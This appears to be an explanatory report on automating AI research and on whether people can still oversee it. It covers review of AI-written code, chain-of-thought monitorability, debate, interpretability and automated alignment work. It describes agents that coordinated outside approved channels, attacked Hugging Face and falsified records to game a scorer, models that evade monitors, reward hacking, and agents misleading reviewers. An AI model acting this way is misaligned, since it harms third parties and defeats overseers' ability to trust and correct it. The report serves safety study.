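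AI systems can also make some of the data themselves. They can write practice tasks in mathematics or programming and check the answers automatically, so a shortage of data should limit those skills least. It is less clear how they could produce plentiful, reliable data on running a business well or choosing a good research question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI would improve quickly at tasks with answers that a computer can verify and slowly at others, unless it discovered something, such as a method for learning from very few examples, that extended the gains to other tasks.

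### Work that resists automation

All the calculations with r assume that AI does all of the research. If people still have to do a tenth of it, Amdahl's law means that this tenth eventually limits how fast the research can go. The same limit applies within the software. If two processes each account for half of a model's computation and AI improves only one of them, the model as a whole can never become more than twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most.

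Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model-building much more than others, so they expect progress to come in "growth spurts." It would speed up while AI worked through the parts it was good at, then slow down when the other parts became the constraint. A spurt could look exactly like the beginning of an explosion. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They cite several prominent researchers who think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

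The main reply is that the unautomated part need not stay the same size. People could spend all their time on the few tasks that AI can't do, and AI might take those over as well. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled this for several research sectors at once. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. The result held even with bottlenecks, if automation of the remaining tasks advanced quickly enough.

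The conclusion then depends on that condition, which is an assumption of the model. The tasks not yet automated include choosing problems and recognising dead ends, and skill at them is hard to test. AI systems have taken over many tasks that people once thought were safe from automation, but progress on the easy nine-tenths of a job is weak evidence of how long the last tenth will take.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

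AI already speeds up the research that improves AI. Nine economists and researchers, led by METR's Tom Cunningham, studied whether this feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one in which AI keeps progress speeding up even if human labour and computing power don't grow. They found that the loop is probably still too weak, but is getting stronger.

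The test multiplies r by two other quantities: how much capability a company gains from better software, and how much research effort it gains from more capable AI. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. In the simple formula, the two other quantities multiply to 1 when research is fully automated and the supply of chips is fixed, so the result depends only on r. When research is only partly automated, they multiply to less than 1, because better software increases research effort less than proportionally.

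The group set r at 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability on Epoch's index, where a model gains about 6.5 points each time its training compute rises 2.7-fold, and they assumed the same gain for software efficiency. For the product to reach 1, each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

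They put the actual gain at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A 9% gain compounded 16 times is a factor of four, which matches a later survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview had roughly quadrupled their output. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true gain below 9%. At 9%, the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs to keep accelerating progress. This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, because a weaker loop can still speed up progress by a limited amount.

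The 9% figure may not be safely below the threshold, because it is an average over more than a year and, according to the paper, the gain per point has probably been rising. The value of r is also uncertain. The paper lists an estimate by Ho that software as a whole improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that number and everything else unchanged, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to roughly 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the paper assumes, each unit of effort is achieving less, and r is lower.

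In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They ask companies to publish data that would narrow the estimate, especially how fast their software efficiency grows, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

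### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers take the possibility seriously but disagree about how likely and how near it is. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research.

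Their predictions diverged beyond that point, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier developers. Twenty-three of the 25 were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as though it would follow naturally from automated research. Their willingness to speculate does not show that they expected one, and they differed widely over when it might happen and how quickly.

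The sample also favours people already interested in the subject. The interviewers invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. They found ten of the participants through personal networks and recommendations, and seven by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement. So 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of what AI researchers in general believe.

A METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, collected forecasts about "effective compute," which combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the software. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions, gave 8%. Both groups answered before the steep rise in automation during 2026 and might well give higher numbers now. But a threefold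 acceleration is much less than the tenfold one in the September paper.

Anthropic's Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimated a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. He said he had come to this view reluctantly. Clark and his 21 co-authors on the September paper thought that within two years AI could automate most AI research projects that take several months, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, a report for the Korean news site inews24.

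These forecasts are about who does the research, while the METR study was about how fast AI would advance. Someone could agree with Clark about 2028 and still expect progress to jump once and then slow down, if they think good ideas will run out quickly or chips will stay scarce.

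## Why might researchers lose track of what they are building?

Researchers can lose track of an AI system for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. They have never been able to fully explain how a trained model works. They now approve more AI-written work than they read, and some of it requires knowledge that the people checking it don't have. Models' written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they do, and a model may act differently if it recognises a test. The evidence is strongest for the volume of AI-written work and the decline in readable reasoning, because researchers have measured both. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise it.

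### Models are trained, not designed

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed." Training sets the billions of numbers inside a model, and no engineer decides what each one is for. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside the finished model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain. But Pachocki writes that the behaviour of the whole can't be described in a way people can fully understand.

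OpenAI's largest training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the company. These results become harder to interpret as models improve. Training favours skills that are easy to measure, so researchers may learn little about a model's other abilities from a rising test score. A model can also be far better than people at one thing and worse at another, which makes it hard to say how capable it is overall.

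The most serious gap in researchers' understanding is how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, which they call generalisation. A company can reward good behaviour during training, but that works best in the situations the training covers. It can also train the model on text that encourages good behaviour. Pachocki warns that further training on very hard goals can then teach the model to bend its apparent principles to fit the goal. He sees no satisfactory theory of generalisation and doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. In the meantime, researchers have to observe what models do, which takes time and requires them to understand what they see.

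Outside researchers describe the same problem as AI companies, which may have some interest in presenting their products as mysterious and powerful. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell wrote in 2025 that designers don't write a model's behaviour into its code and that nobody can yet read it from the numbers the model learns in training (cited in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). This was true of neural networks long before AI took over any research. With automation, researchers may also stop understanding the training code, the data and the experiments.

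### More work than people can read

Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that his colleagues are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that models drive. "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," he added, in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote. Anthropic's measure of automation requires a person to supervise and approve the tasks that Claude "leads," but that person can approve a change without being able to explain it.

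The best measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at an ordinary, mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it goes into the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

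The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then compared that change with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone in the same month, such as a holiday. Output per developer had doubled after ten months. The researchers' cautious estimate is that AI use accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

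The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

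The share of changes that no person reviewed grew from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of changes also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

Yet the code didn't obviously get worse. Reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it caused trouble) stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if weaker review had let through many more serious faults. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

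This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It could also mean that much of the old human review caught little, or that the AI reviewers were good replacements. But a revert happens only after someone notices a fault, so the measure misses faults that nobody has found. It also misses service failures and code that has slowly become harder to maintain. He and his colleagues add that developers may have given AI the safer changes, and they say they cannot rule out that quality fell.

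A frontier developer has more reason to worry about hidden faults than a company that makes a customer-service product. When that product breaks, customers complain and an engineer can undo the change. A flaw in training code or data can pass into the model, where it may go unnoticed, and removing it can require retraining the model.

The same decline in attention shows up closer to AI research. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that output had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software more generally, found that most changes by a person working with an AI tool closed without explicit review. Comments are an imperfect sign of understanding, since a reviewer can read carefully and say nothing. But people may also be losing the skill to read code carefully.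 In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well, were worse at finding bugs and, on average, weren't significantly faster than those who didn't use AI.

### Results that go beyond the checkers' knowledge

More reviewers would not help if none of them could follow the work. Mathematicians faced this problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results it thought worth publishing into 372 families, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

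Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that OpenAI had released about 42% of the main results with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. People have to check the others by reading them. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that results without a Lean proof may contain mistakes. It released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

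Readers found mistakes almost at once. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the collection, but 2% isn't the error rate, because nobody had checked the rest.

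Outside confirmation has come much more slowly, and there seems to be no public count of the results that mathematicians have checked and accepted. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about results without a Lean proof. Among the other reactions Infobae collected, Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI garbage. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called the release "the beginning, not the completion."

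Mathematicians could know from a Lean proof that a theorem is true before anyone can explain why. In September, OpenAI released a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes this case and a later result in physics, for which OpenAI has withheld a 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide whether it convinces them.

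AI research has no general counterpart to Lean. A researcher can run a new training method and see whether a score rises, and for many purposes that is enough. But the score doesn't show why the method worked or whether it also made the model more willing to deceive people. If experts struggle with results in mathematics, where a computer can sometimes guarantee the answer, they will probably find it even harder to judge an AI system's claim that a much stronger model is safe. Some researchers hope that other AI systems can help them judge such claims.

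### Written reasoning that reveals less

Researchers can partly get around these problems with models that reason before they answer. Such a model writes out a chain of thought, which a person or another model can read for signs of trouble. Suppose an agent can't repair a program and writes that it will change the test so that the broken program passes. A monitor that reads this can catch the cheating even when the final code looks fine.

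*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a mid-2025 position paper, argued that reading a model's written reasoning was a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers were among its authors, as Gizmodo noted. In his essay, Pachocki explains that the method can work because OpenAI tries to reward a model only for its final result and not for its reasoning, which gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. If the company punished every suspicious sentence, the model might learn to omit the sentence and keep the plan. Even without such pressure, the method can't reveal a tendency that a model acts on without writing anything down.

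By September 2026, monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour was working less well. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how far the written reasoning contains the information a monitor needs to catch misbehaviour. It was significantly lower in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that OpenAI tested the model both in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where testers gave it an incentive to evade the monitor.

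Pachocki gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which brings back some of the pressure it wanted to avoid. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And they can now do more without writing anything down, so a monitor may be unable to see how they reached an answer. All three causes could grow stronger as models improve. Pachocki thinks researchers may find remedies, including monitors that read a model's internal activity directly.

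OpenAI's safety overview is less alarming than the headline result that Astra could evade monitors, which comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so. The company has seen no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and its tests suggest that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol does. The measurements therefore show that monitoring has become less reliable, not that the model is more dangerous. But reports of good behaviour are also less reassuring if they relied on that monitoring.

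Future designs could make models' reasoning even harder for people to read. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same network layers several times, letting the model do more work before it writes the next word. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about what other companies might do once OpenAI had made the technique normal. They thought the technique could eventually lead to models whose reasoning people cannot read at all. That is a prediction, but competing companies have an obvious reason to adopt a more efficient design.

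### Tests that a model can recognise

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it would elsewhere. A model that has learned to follow rules when it seems to be tested may pass every test and break the same rules in ordinary use. It could learn this without any long-term plan, because training rewards whatever the graders approve of and the model could learn to act on signs that a grader is present. Pachocki therefore considers it crucial that future models keep to human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

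The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 give some evidence that models take account of the examiner. They had formed a detailed, partly mistaken idea of how an automatic scorer would judge them, and they researched how to alter the records they expected it to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. This shows that models can reason about a test and try to look better in it, but these agents misbehaved during the test itself, so they aren't evidence that models behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

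Readable reasoning also helps researchers judge whether to trust a model's results. If the model writes that a task looks artificial, they can treat the result with suspicion, but they may accept the result if the model reaches the same conclusion without writing it down.

### How OpenAI missed its own agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test the cybersecurity skills of several models, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On 8 July, some of them began to communicate through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

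The agents started to communicate on 8 July, and the attack began on 11 July. Most of the agents had stopped by the end of the next day, many because their runs ended. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's August technical report.

OpenAI then brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for a total of six days on its premises. They concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Together, the agents had reached milestones that none could have reached alone. In their written reasoning, they identified the attack as outside their assigned tasks, but they joined it anyway. Pachocki points out that the agents still followed a rule against manipulating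 people, so OpenAI's training had not failed completely.

The incident is a warning about scale as much as about misbehaviour. Although the agents had written down revealing thoughts, OpenAI took days to make the connection. The outside investigators knew what they were looking for and had some 1,300 complete records, but each record was so long that they gave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". They had to go back to OpenAI twice for clarification and fuller data. METR still could not say why so many agents had stopped early on 12 July.

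Their report doesn't cover OpenAI's own detection and investigation, so it can't answer the most important question about oversight, which is whether the company lacked alarms, ignored them or failed to understand them. The setting was also unusual. The test called for hacking skill, and many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Agents doing ordinary office work might not behave this way, but AI research also includes tasks that turn out to be impossible.

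Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one people will get. METR has since argued that independent investigators should look for the root causes of such behaviour, including any training run that encouraged it. The Decoder reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. OpenAI paused some training for a while after the July incident.

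### How far the comparison with medicines goes

People have long relied on things they could not explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody showed how it relieves pain until the pharmacologist John Vane did in 1971. Scientists still debate how general anaesthetics make patients unconscious. Doctors and regulators accept such medicines because trials show what they do. On this view, nobody needs to know what each number inside an AI model is for, as long as the model works well in tests and in use. The flat revert rate that He and colleagues found is evidence of that kind and deserves some weight, even though few people read the code.

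As with medicines, good evidence about an AI model's outcomes can make up for a missing explanation of how it works. The comparison is weaker when the outcomes are harder to observe. Experience with aspirin accumulates because a tablet sold today contains the same molecule as one sold decades ago, whereas a frontier developer may replace its model within months. Unlike a drug, an AI model can recognise a test, exchange messages with other models about how to influence the result, and help design and test its successor. A drug trial can wait years for side effects to appear, but a company in a race may not wait that long.

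Drug makers also understand far more about how they make a medicine than about how it works in the body. They know which substance is in the tablet and what happens at each step in the factory. Bodkin and colleagues note that regulators certify the knowledge of certain people in drug manufacturing, as they do for nuclear plant operators. A frontier developer whose staff approve training code they haven't read is losing knowledge of how its product is made, and the long history of useful medicines whose workings were poorly understood doesn't excuse that loss.

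Their proposal makes the same distinction. Independent auditors would pick an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They would need to thoroughly understand its design, how the code behaves and how the work was done, but they wouldn't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they understood it.

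## What can oversight mean when no person can check the work directly?

When nobody can check an AI system's work directly, people can check it indirectly, using other AI systems, measurements of a model's internal activity, or proofs that a computer verifies. All of these methods still need human judgement at some point. In experiments, the gains have been mostly modest, and nearly all were measured on questions whose answers the researchers already knew. The law mostly assumes that a person can follow what the system is doing.

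### The person the law assumes

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The overseer must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

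The article covers uses such as hiring and doesn't address research that AI systems do at an AI developer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with similar but less specific rules. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary risk management framework. According to an article in the National Law Review, the framework calls for organisations to define who oversees a system and recommends that people be able to shut it down or modify it.

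According to the same article, these frameworks all assume that a person can observe, evaluate and intervene. Evaluation is likely to fail first as the work speeds up. A computer can record everything an agent does at almost any speed, and a stop button works as well on a fast system as on a slow one, but people can't read any faster. Intervention depends on evaluation, because a person who sees nothing wrong has no reason to stop the system. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had its agents' records and the power to stop them, but it didn't work out in time what was happening.

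People also miss errors when they do read the records. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* and found that participants overlooked small but consequential errors in a long log of an agent's steps. Displays that drew attention to the steps gave useful context, but could also make people feel justified in trusting the agent too much. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, concludes that human review, like other checks, must be shown to be reliable.

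### AI reviewers that flag problems

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they could not check unaided. The simplest is to have a second model read the work and flag what looks wrong, so that a person only has to examine those parts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that people can't practically check every action of a very capable system, but an AI judge that is cheap to run can, although it will usually be weaker than the system it oversees. The person still has to decide whether each objection is right. They also need to know how often the judge misses a problem, because nobody looks at the work it passes.

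Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when criticism helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's work. The stronger model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also worked without the critic, receiving input only from the model that wrote the solution. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by about 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. A single round of criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange.

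In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but the result suggests testing whether an AI reviewer spots more errors than the judge, and whether the judge verifies what the reviewer reports, before anyone relies on it.

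People can make the same mistake as those judges. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered 122 questions that an automated system passed to them because confidence in the AI's answer was low. One form of AI help raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions where the AI was right. On the 76 questions where the AI was wrong and people needed to correct it, the gain was only 5 points and may have been due to chance.

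An AI reviewer can also be unable to judge the work it is given. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined solutions to science problems that reach the answer without the skill the problem was meant to test. For example, a model might find a number by repeatedly narrowing a range when the problem called for mathematical analysis. Every step is correct, so a reviewer looking for wrong steps finds nothing. AI judges tended to miss such shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves. They also disagreed about what counted as a shortcut, so someone has to decide which judge to believe. On the same 300 solutions, judges based on Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while one based on GPT-5.2 flagged 46%.

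### Debate before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 having two copies of a model argue for different answers in front of a judge. Each attacks the other's claims, the judge picks a winner, and the developer trains the models to win. If it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one, honesty becomes the best strategy. The judge has to recognise which argument survives the attack, but doesn't have to find the answer alone.

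In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people across five experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The share of judges who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI system argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

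Debate helped people correct themselves, but more than four in ten still chose the wrong answer on questions where random guessing would be right half the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. AI judges did not benefit consistently. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. A company that replaced human judges with AI ones to save time could therefore lose the benefit of debate.

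Debaters can also sway judges through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to exploit people's attachment to the first thing they hear. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten arguments, whichever suspect it accused. The study was too small to show which technique worked.

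The researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so those in ordinary debates might be weaker. But training would also select for persuasive tricks, and over many more attempts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

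When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the true answers. But in early experiments the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limiting objections to 150 words fixed this but made them less detailed. The researchers could see the problem because they knew the answers to the math questions. Without known answers, they would have had much less warning that the judge was being fooled.

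### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

The gap in ability between overseer and overseen matters because developers may want to use each trusted model to check a stronger one, which would then check the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well this could work by having language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tried to escape oversight and the other tried to prevent it. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten times out of eleven.

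They used the results to calculate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points if the overseers used the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the truthful side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
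| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks best only because a judge could score 50% by guessing. The success rates fall further as the gap grows, though not always because stronger models are better at deceiving. In the code game, stronger models wrote more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to spot.

These numbers don't predict what would happen at a frontier developer. The researchers instructed the models to misbehave, the games were simple, and real overseers would have tools and several layers of defence. A developer could also keep the gap below 400 points. The pattern across the games is more useful than any one percentage because it shows that an overseer's chance of success depends heavily on the task.

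Engels and colleagues also point out that the risk accumulates. If each round of oversight fails independently with probability p, the chance that all n rounds succeed is (1 − p)^n. With p at 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, this chance drops below one half after seven rounds. Seven rounds would take three and a half years at a company that builds a new model every six months, but only seven months at one that builds a new model every month.

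### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could give overseers evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. This matters more now that some models' written reasoning reveals less. One common method starts with examples that people can already label, such as honest and dishonest answers. Researchers record the network's activity as the model produces each answer and look for a pattern that separates the two groups. They may also change the pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, they can build a detector for that pattern and use it on new work.

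Some patterns in a model's internal activity have practical uses. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues traced a model's refusal of harmful requests to a single direction in that activity, which can be adjusted to make refusal more or less likely. AI agents have since used this finding to make models harder to trick. But this kind of control is still partial. Carro and colleagues tried to give small open models a particular belief by adjusting the models' internal activity. Their best method combined this with written instructions, and the models' answers still matched the intended belief only 79% of the time.

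A person has to judge whether the pattern stands for deception or only for something that happened to accompany it in the labelled examples. Those examples have to come from cases where people could tell what was true, so people can't learn from the examples alone whether the detector also works on a much more capable model that is deceiving them about something they can't check.

### Proofs that a computer checks

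Machine-checked proofs, like the Lean proofs in OpenAI's mathematics release, let people trust a result without following the argument. The computer rejects any false step, no matter how clever or untrustworthy the author is.

People still have to read the statement the computer has checked and decide whether it means what they think it means. A proof that a program never writes outside its own folder doesn't help if the danger is an email it sends. The main advantage is that the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Proof could be valuable for software with clear requirements, including the systems that contain AI agents during tests. But nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive people" as a formal statement, so proof can't yet answer the question that overseers of a frontier model care about most.

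### Handing safety research to AI

If AI speeds up the development of stronger models, it might also speed up the work of making them safe. The best evidence so far that it can comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten alignment failures that public tests can measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed ways to train a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents then saw the scores, shared their findings and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

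The best methods improved results on all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours each. It took an average of 6.4 hours for the best AI method to beat the best human idea, and it did so on all seven.

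Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is, since some attempts score well by luck. The researchers suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, AI agents search for methods, and people refine the most promising ones.

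In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version it produced scored 65% on an automated audit of the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. A somewhat weaker model can therefore do useful safety work on a stronger one when it has a good metric to aim at. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

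The hardest safety questions lack a good way to score answers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argue that even honest AI systems doing safety research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. Somebody has to decide what a test result implies about a model in real use, and human judgement on such questions is unreliable. If people train these systems by approving their work, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Other sciences correct such mistakes through later experiments, but if a model is dangerous, the next evidence of a mistake might be the harm it causes.

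### Do the overseers share the faults?

The same paper raises the main objection to using AI to check AI. Models trained on similar data in similar ways may have the same blind spots. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is about one in ten. A reader would see the same ten reassuring results in both cases.

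The experiment by Chen and colleagues has a mild form of this problem. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead its reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 did most of this research, and it also approved the code and made the final decision on suspected cheating. The 2.4% figure includes only cheating that these checks could catch.

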